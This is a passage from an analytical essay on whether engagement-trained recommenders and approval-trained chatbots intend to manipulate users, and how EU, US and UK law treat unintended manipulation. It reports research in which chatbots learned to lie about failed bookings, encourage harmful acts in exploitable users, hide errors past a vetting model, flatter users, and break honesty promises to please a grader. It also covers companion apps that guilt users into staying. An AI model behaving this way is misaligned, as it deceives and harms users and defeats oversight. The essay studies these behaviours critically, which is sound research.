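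"What they like" is ambiguous, however. For 806 users, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's selection was more emotional and more hostile to the other party, and it left users feeling worse about that party. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. In a study of 715 X users, Epstein and colleagues measured how well users' stated values matched those expressed in posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts they followed scored 0.302, while the values the algorithm amplified scored −0.150. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

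Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm treats the replies as interest, and it then shows them more of the same. They have not tested this causally. If they are right, the feed exploits users' existing readiness to argue. It doesn't have to change anyone, so the five premises do not cover a kind of influence that many people would call manipulative. Under the behavioural account, the recommender still intends the reply if it would show something else when the user was certain to reply anyway.

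A second rival explanation is the supply of content. Stray and colleagues expect journalists, politicians and other creators to adapt to whatever a widely used ranking rewards. Experiments on individual feeds can't detect this, because all the feeds draw on the same supply of posts. If nearly every available post is angry, a recommender will show angry posts whatever it has learned. Even if its objective rewards anger, anger doesn't explain its choices, so making people angry is neither its behavioural intention nor its function. Ascribing a desire for anger to the recommender doesn't help to predict what it shows either.

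The purpose may instead lie with the creators. If a columnist writes angrily but would write calmly if her readers were already furious, she intends to make them furious. If she repeats the columns that succeed in provoking readers, provocation is also a function of her columns. But if creators turned to anger because the ranking favoured it, the ranking and the creators form a larger system that does select for anger. Wood's phrase "manipulation without a manipulator" may then fit better than blaming either alone.

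The remaining rival explanation is that the recommender only predicts the next click. If it changes nobody, there is no influence on beliefs or moods to judge. If it changes people but gains nothing from this in training, the change counts as a side effect under all four notions. The recommender has no incentive to produce the change, no behavioural intention to produce it and no function of producing it, and we can predict the feed from the ranking rule without mentioning desires.

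These verdicts apply to the click predictor but may not hold for the process that produced it. If agitating versions win the engineers' monthly comparison because agitated people come back, the selection process has an incentive to agitate people. Agitating people is then a function of the surviving version's choices, in the sense that those choices were selected for that effect. The process also meets the behavioural test if it would stop favouring those versions once people were certain to be agitated anyway.

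### From selected influence to manipulation

Proof that a platform's training selected for changes in its users would not show that the platform manipulates them, because a good mathematics tutor is also selected for the changes it produces in its students. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* sets accidental influence aside and then divides the remaining influence into types. The final premise omits this second step.

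One repair is to limit how much a system may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on each single shift in a person's preferences and another on the total over time, both measured against what would have happened under a baseline policy. This develops the idea behind the penalties Carroll and colleagues used. Such limits are a sensible way to flag large or rapid changes, but they don't measure how the changes come about. An honest documentary that persuades someone to give up meat could exceed a cap, while a long series of small deceptions might stay below both.

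Asking people what they want to see comes closer to the objection. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt users' timelines from the tweets they said they valued, the new timelines contained less anger and partisan hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with users' existing views. People can sincerely ask for content that misleads them, so their approval does not rule out manipulation, but their disapproval is stronger evidence. If someone asked the unemployed man at noon whether he wanted more clips about national decline at midnight, he would probably say no. That answer alone would show only that the app serves him badly. Together with proof that training selected those clips because gloom keeps him watching, it would make a strong case that the app manipulates him.

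## Chatbots trained on user approval

Developers of video apps have to infer from viewing habits whether people like what they are shown, but chatbot developers can ask users directly by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Users press these buttons just after reading the reply, so training on their ratings scores the chatbot by the mood and beliefs it leaves them with.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound, and it isn't. Frank criticism would inform her but annoy her, so she would be happier with praise, even though it would mislead her. If pleased users press thumbs-up more often, training on those ratings will make praise more common. Training on retention works similarly, but the score counts whether she sends another message or comes back the next day. Anything that makes her reluctant to leave raises that score, whether it is a useful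 answer or a feeling of guilt.

Learning to predict text gives a language model no such incentive, but training on ratings does, even when the ratings come from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies also want ratings from users. These ratings are free, reflect the satisfaction and use that companies want to increase, and help companies tailor replies to individuals. User ratings are also easier for a model to exploit. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can adapt its tricks to a user based on the conversation so far and perhaps notes from earlier ones.

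### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process until ratings levelled off.

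They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as to drink, gamble or steal | To encourage the desire, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not hearing about errors, although the booking tool always failed | To lie that the booking had worked, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
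| Advice | Conversations in which they went on to do something harmful they had been considering | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them did it |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and advises her to keep track of the stock so that nobody notices. Before this training, the model mostly behaved well, except that it gave some harmful replies in the advice conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because the method explores only by sampling different replies at random, and the best-rated replies often went against the model's safety training. They found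 the same pattern in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google.

The settings differ in how much the reward depends on changing the person. In the booking setting, the user gives a good rating because she falsely believes she has a ticket. In the advice setting, the chatbot gets higher ratings later if it persuades the user to act. But the pharmacist already wants permission to steal, and the political users already hold their views, so training rewards the chatbot for pleasing them, not for making them keener on theft or more extreme. The therapy replies are the most shocking, but the lie about the ticket is clearer evidence of an incentive to change what someone believes. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think better suits deeper and more lasting changes in what people value.

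### Targeting the exploitable few

Many real users in therapy-like conversations would rate a hard truth higher than encouragement they knew was bad for them, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Only "gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes describing these users as gullible or overdependent on it, and the others as independent.

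Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A made-up example shows why training rewards this. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. Giving everybody honest advice gets an average rating of 6.94, and encouraging everybody gets 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable 2% gets 7.04, which is slightly better than honesty and the highest average any policy can reach.

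The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even without the word "gullible", which Williams and colleagues removed from the notes in follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.

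In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot trained on the made-up ratings above would also sometimes encourage the wrong person, because encouragement would get the higher rating on average whenever the user is more likely than not to be gameable.

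### Safeguards that moved the problem

Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original model for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or toxic language. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained models' scores were no different from the original's.

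The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they entered the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to hide booking errors by talking users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The vetoing model missed much of this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

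When the researchers blocked one way of getting approval, training produced another, just as the retrained video app turns to cliffhangers after its makers ban provocative posts. Someone who assumed the chatbot wanted a good rating would have predicted this better than someone who relied on a list of its old replies. But the evidence concerns the chatbot together with its training, so it doesn't show that a finished chatbot, without further training, would look for a new method when an old one failed.

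### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly because deliberately training a chatbot to exploit them could be unethical. Some of their assumptions are also unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up smoking on a chatbot's advice don't reliably reward it afterwards. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is in products, but they show that it can develop when some users reward it, even if those users are only 2% of the total.

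The simulation may also underestimate the problem. Its conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than the shorter ones did. The experiment did not test slow forms of influence, such as making someone dependent over several months.

At about the same time, a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that models trained on human feedback became better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. These people were evaluating answers to factual and coding questions, so the stakes were lower than in the therapy setting. But evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model has less information about them.

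In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its evaluation scores were good and users in an A/B test seemed to like it.

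Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter users. User approval influenced the result both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. This fits an incentive-based explanation well, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of rewarding approval is hard to isolate. It is also unclear whether the model flattered people to win their approval or had simply become more flattering.

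### Is this intent?

The chatbot encourages only the users who will reward encouragement. Con artists choose victims the same way, so the chatbot can seem to have been trying to exploit people.

The behavioural test, however, is to observe what a system does once the outcome is guaranteed. Williams and colleagues instead varied whether encouragement would work. To run the test, they would need gameable users who were certain to give a good rating whatever the chatbot said. If the chatbot gave these users honest advice, that would suggest it had encouraged the other gameable users for the sake of the rating.

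The experiment with colours shows that a chatbot can be selective by following a simple rule. It could seem a shrewd judge of character just by learning to encourage people who like red. If people who like blue became the gameable ones, a frozen chatbot with this rule would keep encouraging people who like red and, like the frozen recommender, would switch only after further training. The version with identical openings is somewhat better evidence of flexibility, because the chatbot had to respond to what each person said. Even there, it may have learned only which replies tend to come from people who give good ratings.

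The case that the encouragement has a function is much stronger. The chatbot encourages the pharmacist because encouragement won approval from users like her during training, even if the chatbot has no representation of approval.

Williams and colleagues looked for something closer to a plan by giving a trained therapy chatbot a hidden scratchpad for reasoning before it replied. They compared its reasoning about the same user with and without the traits of a gameable person. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even in situations the researchers chose to make this as difficult as possible. Sometimes it misread the situation to make the justification work. Quite often it supported manipulating or deceiving users, supposedly for their own benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive without appealing to their welfare.

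Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). The chatbot had not used a scratchpad in training, so rewards had not directly shaped this reasoning. They suggest the chatbot may have internalized the excuses it had learned to give users.

The rationalisations are weak evidence either way. Joan would probably also say that her gifts were kind, and she still passes the test for intending her relatives' guilt. But a system with only a habit of encouraging certain people could produce the same rationalisations if asked to reason first. The passages that explicitly discuss whether to manipulate someone are better evidence of a strategy, if the reasoning guides the reply. Williams and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion, because other research has found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Researchers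 could test this by replacing "she will trust me if I agree" with "she will see through me if I agree" in the scratchpad and checking whether the reply changes.

### Shaped by reward, or aiming at it?

All of this could be true of a chatbot that isn't pursuing high ratings. The researcher Alex Turner made a general version of this objection in 2022, arguing that reward shapes a system during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal.

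In reinforcement learning, the reward determines the size and direction of each adjustment to the system's parameters. This procedure doesn't require the system to represent the reward, let alone want it. A chatbot could learn to agree with worried people just as the agent in the CoinRun experiment learned to run to the right.

Mathematical proofs show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward if they take every relevant situation into account repeatedly. When they don't, they may never learn to pursue the highest reward. For example, heroin might be more rewarding than anything else in a person's life, but if she has never tried it, that reward hasn't shaped her, and she can foresee what it would do to her and avoid it.

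The example is less persuasive than it looks, because reward isn't the only thing that shapes human motives, so people may be a poor guide to systems trained intensively on a score. Programmers can also build an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Such an agent does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. The objection therefore shows that we can't infer that a system pursues reward just because it was trained on reward, but some trained systems may still pursue it.

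That is a serious problem for anyone who infers intent directly from the training objective, but it matters less for the question of manipulation, because a manipulator doesn't need to want reward. A salesman who flatters customers wants them to sign, whether or not he thinks about the pleasure he'll feel afterwards. Likewise, a chatbot could learn to aim at making people feel approved of, or at keeping them in the conversation, without any concept of a rating. It would then intend to influence the user even though reward was not its target.

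A flattering chatbot might therefore have learned at least three different things: a habit of flattery, an aim of pleasing the user, or an aim of getting a good score. Any of these may produce identical replies in ordinary conversations.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to detect reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn high reward without doing this.

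Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A boat-racing program that spun in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward to seek. Conversely, a coding model that decided not to cheat on a test only because it expected a grader to catch it would be seeking reward, even though it behaved as its designers hoped. The booking chatbot's lies are plainly reward-hacking, but it is unclear whether the chatbot was also reward-seeking.

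If reward-seeking guides a model's behaviour, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. To test this, Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the desired belief as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models responded, so that the models couldn't copy the behaviour. Telling the models what the grader likes would have been a poor test, because they might not have believed it or might have realised they were being tested.

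Another difficulty is that a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy uses the style it was taught the grader prefers, an aim of pleasing users can't explain the choice. To test the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

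They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish the job only by breaking its promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. When it had learned the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

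Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training.

For an incentive-based account, this is much better evidence than a high score. The late version of o3 acted differently because it predicted a different result, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The method also avoids the problem with Ward and colleagues' test of GPT-4, where the added sentence could change how the model interpreted the situation.

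These results support only limited conclusions about chatbots. The o3 versions were not finished products, and Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. They suggest that a model may be most aware of what is rewarded in the setting it was trained for, such as conversation for a chat model trained on human ratings or programming for a model trained on coding tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding being changed.

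Reinforcement learning may not always turn models into reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result.

A reward-seeker will be honest if the grader rewards honesty, at least while it thinks a grader is involved, so reward-seeking isn't in itself manipulation, either. The two coincide when the grader is the user, because the chatbot can then get a good score only by producing a favourable reaction in her. The same experimental design could test for this. One copy of a chatbot would learn that users say they want criticism but rate praise higher, and the other that users say they want praise but rate criticism higher.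 If both copies followed the ratings rather than what users asked for, it would be hard to describe the chatbot as merely having a habit of flattery.

### Why training might favour one over another

Whether a chatbot ends up with a habit or an aim may depend on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would select reasoning about reward over behaviour that just happens to earn it. In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

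Suppose a chatbot trains for 1,000 rounds, all of them therapy conversations. A habit of encouraging people and a general strategy of working out what the rater wants could both earn reward in every round. If the rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the habit helps only in the 10 therapy rounds, while the general strategy can still help in all 1,000. This is a reason to think that Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which trained on a few narrow settings, mostly learned habits. The same findings might therefore not hold for commercial models, which train on a much wider range of tasks.

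In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures responsible. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and they want to test them with measurements. For questions about intent, the framework is mainly useful because it replaces the claim that "training rewarded flattery" with a measurement of how much each pressure contributed to the spread of flattery.

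Training can spread a trait that is never rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which reward depended only on the quality of an action, but some actions also had a second trait that didn't affect the reward. Training made this trait more common when it was more common among good actions, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones. If no action had the trait, it couldn't spread.

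A chatbot trained on user approval could become gushing because the replies that solved people's problems also happened to be warm. Its warmth might well make users feel closer to it, but that effect would be a by-product, like the thumping of a heart, and not the warmth's function. To show that flattery was selected for its effect on people, a developer would have to compare the ratings of equally useful replies with and without it.

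Even if a model has aims, several different aims could lead to a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that do well in training, and argues that there is no special reason to expect it over the others. It also allows that aligned motivations can do nearly as well if developers choose their methods carefully. A chatbot that wants to help people might therefore get almost as many thumbs-up ratings as one that only wants high ratings.

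### Rewarded, requested or copied

Much of the evidence that chatbots can manipulate people is unrelated to what training rewarded. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to pursue a harmful hidden objective. Some participants saw labels that identified its manipulative tactics and possible motives as they chatted. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without the labels. This is encouraging evidence for labels as a defence, but because the researchers supplied the objective, the experiment can't show that training would have given the chatbot one.

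The same paper cites research in which models told only to be persuasive resorted to flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. The request explains why the model tries to persuade, but not where it learned these tactics. Some probably come from human writing, where flattery is common, and others may come from training on ratings. A manipulative reply can therefore combine an operator's aim with a technique the model learned in training.

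Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, are the hardest case to judge. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with American adults, such replies kept people in the conversation up to 14 times as long as an ordinary farewell did, by some measures, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps showed no sign of these tactics, so companion apps don't inevitably use them.

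These results support the claim that making users feel guilty as they leave can increase engagement, so an app trained on retention would have an incentive to do it. They don't show that any app learned the tactic through such training. The company might have told its characters to be clingy, or the model might be imitating fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay.

Someone with access to the company's systems could find out why the chatbot makes users feel guilty. If the guilt-tripping disappears when the company's instructions are removed, the company probably requested it. If it was already as common before the model was trained on retention, the model probably copied it. If it became more common during that training, and only where it kept people talking, training selected it for that effect. Lawyers in cases against chatbot companies have an interest in the companies' internal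 records, since outsiders see only the conversations.

The categories can also overlap. Suppose a company tests two sets of instructions for its companion chatbot, one warm and one needy, and keeps whichever brings more people back the next day. The needy version wins, and nobody asks why. Someone at the company wrote the instructions and the model learned its lines from fiction, but the character is in use because it brings people back by making them feel bad about leaving.

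## Responsibility and law when nobody intended the influence

Suppose a woman stops seeing her friends because her companion chatbot makes her feel guilty whenever she leaves it. She can't sue the chatbot, which owns nothing and isn't a legal person. If an incentive-based account implies that the chatbot intended to make her feel guilty, the company's lawyers might even argue in its defence that the intent was the chatbot's and that nobody at the company shared it.

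In reply to this worry, Carroll and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for systems that have intent in their sense. That seems right, because one party's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. A landlord who hires a con artist to fill his flats is no less guilty because the con artist is guilty too. Courts have also long dealt with purposeful behaviour by creatures they can't blame. As Gervais and Nay point out, courts make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does without deciding what the animal intended. They add that, unlike animals, AI systems have objectives that identifiable people designed, which strengthens the case against the keeper.

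A system's intent is more useful as evidence about the product than as an excuse for its maker. If a chatbot makes people feel guilty only when they are about to leave, the company has released a product that uses guilt to keep them. A court can then ask whether the company planned this, knew about it or should have found out.

### Whose intent, and whose carelessness

Courts can often find a person who had the intent. If engineers chose the needy character because guilt keeps people talking, they intended the guilt, and the woman's lawyers don't need a theory of AI intent. If a swindler writes his letters with a chatbot, the intent is his. A charity that tells a chatbot to raise money by any means is a less obvious case, since it may never have thought that the chatbot might mention a donor's late mother. Gervais and Nay would apply agency law, under which someone who gives an agent wide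 discretion usually bears the risk of how the agent uses it.

According to Gervais and Nay, courts in injury cases often accept a deliberate design choice in place of an intention to harm. The manufacturer need not have wanted to hurt anyone if it built the product to have a certain effect and that effect foreseeably caused the injury. This works well for a cancellation page that someone made confusing on purpose. It is harder to apply to the video app, whose engineers wanted to find clips people like and never chose to make anyone gloomy.

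Negligence doesn't require intent. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen. Recklessness requires more. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Suppose the company releases the video app in January. In March an analyst reports that people who see gloomy clips at midnight watch twenty minutes longer and sleep an hour less, but in June the company is still training on watch time. In January the company was at most negligent, and only if a reasonable company would have checked for such effects. If its managers understood the report and carried on without a good reason, they were reckless by June. If they had instead cancelled the study because they feared the result, a court could call this wilful blindness and treat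 it as knowledge. And if they kept the clips for the extra twenty minutes, they now intend the gloom as a means to more viewing, although nobody intended it in January and the program itself may not have changed.

American courts can also treat a harm as intended if the person who caused it knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, a widely used summary of the law, would generally limit this rule to harm to a particular person or a small group. Without that limit, the rule could cover most large platforms, because a company with a hundred million users can be almost sure that any change will leave some of them worse off. A builder who expects some accidents on a long project doesn't intend them. A company that knows its app will keep some unidentified people awake is in much the same position, so recklessness seems a better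 description.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments that are relevant to what companies can claim they didn't foresee. In fifty trials, they asked an AI agent to build a working server and kept breaking things it needed, but the agent never switched goals. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. The goals came from the experimenters' instructions, so the results don't show that training creates aims nobody wanted. But a company that gives an agent a goal should now expect it to choose some of the means itself, possibly including deception.

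### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

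It is unclear how "purposefully" fits with "or the effect". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces "or the effect" to a change in the original proposal, which covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. But that phrase applies to the distortion, while "purposefully" applies to the techniques. A lawyer for the video app could therefore concede that the app distorts what people do but argue that nobody chose its techniques on purpose.

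That argument fails under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The Commission states that the ban on purposefully manipulative techniques covers AI systems that manipulate people without any human intending them to. A technique need only "objectively" aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system may have learned such techniques because its training data are full of them (the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this point). It may also have learned them because manipulation earned approval in training on human feedback, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

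The Commission also holds that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, to the business that uses the system, or to the system itself. Human intent to distort behaviour is therefore sufficient for this part of the ban but not necessary. In one of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a chatbot to encourage healthy habits, and the chatbot urges some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions, the ban applies regardless of what the provider intended.

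The ban has an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". The Commission says that a system which behaves this way isn't using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, while the law firm Freshfields notes that incidental manipulation may escape it. The official text supports both statements, since the ban doesn't require human intent but exempts incidental behaviour if the safeguards are in place. A company therefore can't establish that manipulation was incidental just by showing that its engineers didn't intend it.

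The Commission doesn't define "incidental", but its examples suggest a contrast between techniques a system has learned and side effects of what it does. If so, the Commission's rule would cover the recommender that learned to agitate users to get a second click. The altered version, which shows the provocative post only because more people click on it, agitates them incidentally. An incentive-based account would classify some cases differently. A language model that copied a swindler's phrases from its training data had no incentive to change anyone's mind, yet the Commission's example about training data seems to cover it. An account based on function fits that example better, if a copied phrase can keep the function it had for the swindler.

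The safeguard requirement makes more sense as a rule about responsibility than as part of a definition of purpose, because adding a warning label can't change what training made the system pursue. Under such a rule, a company can excuse an effect as accidental only if it took reasonable care to prevent the harm.

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue in court that the Act's preamble removes the need to prove that a provider intended *harm*, but not the need to prove that anyone intended to *manipulate*. It could add that the Commission itself wants the prohibitions read narrowly because the fines are so high. Still, the Commission's reading seems better. It keeps "purposefully"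 meaningful by excluding incidental behaviour, and it doesn't reward companies for failing to examine what their systems have learned.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, adding two prohibitions to Article 5 and removing none. The new prohibitions concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not manipulative intent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 27 July as the date the amendment entered into force. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December as the date the new prohibitions start to apply.

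For the unemployed man with the video app, harm and causation may be harder to establish than purpose. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly, mentions insomnia as a possible result of addictive design, and says that long-lasting harm typically counts as significant. Six months of fear and poor sleep might therefore qualify as significant harm. But a regulator would have to show a plausible link to the app, and losing his job could explain much of his gloom.

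He might do better under Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm and covers effects as well as objectives, but it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". Recent unemployment is arguably such a vulnerability.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, in which seemingly insignificant conversations gradually worsen someone's state of mind. The Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. But the ban requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, and staying for one more message hardly seems like a decision. Krook also warns against relying on labels that identify a chatbot as a machine, because some evidence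 suggests that they increase users' trust in it.

### Reading "purposefully" through incentives

Before the Act was final, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a more technical way to identify "purposefully manipulative techniques", a phrase already in the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. They interpreted the phrase using Carroll and colleagues' notions of incentive, intent and covertness. Regulators would look for cases where a system earns reward by using a particular action to pursue an outcome, and where people are largely unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

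Franklin and colleagues suggest conditions for deciding whether a system aims for an outcome. Their conditions are much like Ashton's, but they replace his condition about aiming with a requirement that the outcome benefit the system. An investigator with access to the company could check these conditions against the training objective and the system's records without deciding whether the system has a mind.

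As a definition, though, the proposal is narrower than the Commission's reading. Under it, as under Ashton's definition, the two-post recommender would not count as aiming to agitate anyone, because it can't recognise agitation. Requiring covertness would also exclude some influence that the Act is meant to cover, since the preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that guilt trips are a problem for tying manipulation closely to covertness. Their conditions are probably more useful as one way to prove purpose than as the only way.

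They also wanted the Act to protect preferences as well as behaviour. A system might change what someone wants today and affect her decisions only years later, when nobody would connect the two. The final text still refers to behaviour. The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment, but the interference must still result in a distorted decision or behaviour.

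### Two rules for trading programs

Financial law shows why an intent requirement matters. Suppose a trading program learns that placing large sell orders and cancelling them seconds later lowers the price, so it can buy cheaply. Traders call this spoofing. Nobody told the program to do it or knew that it would. Gervais and Nay use a similar example to explain what scholars call the responsibility gap, where conduct fits the description of an offence but nobody has the required state of mind.

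In American law, liability mostly depends on the defendant's state of mind. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits trading that moves a price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The ban on spoofing in commodity markets applies to orders that a trader places intending to cancel them. In securities fraud cases, most courts also accept some forms of recklessness. If nobody at a firm had any idea what its trading program had learned, prosecutors would struggle to prove a case under any of these rules.

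Britain's civil rules on market abuse don't require intent, so the regulator can act against a firm without proving what anybody there had in mind. An order can amount to manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and the rules expressly cover algorithmic trading. Purpose can still matter, because a firm may have a defence if it shows that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal prosecution for misleading the market still requires a guilty mind.

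The EU's ban on manipulative AI is closer to the British approach, but also requires significant harm. A rule based on effects alone is easier to apply to a market than to a person's mood or opinions. Exchanges record every order, and an order that nobody wants filled gives a false picture of demand. There is no comparable record of what a person would have felt or thought without the influence. Without the word "purposefully", the EU's ban would also cover AI systems that change people only by accident, as the stranger in the shop changed Daniel.

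### How plaintiffs plead purpose and knowledge

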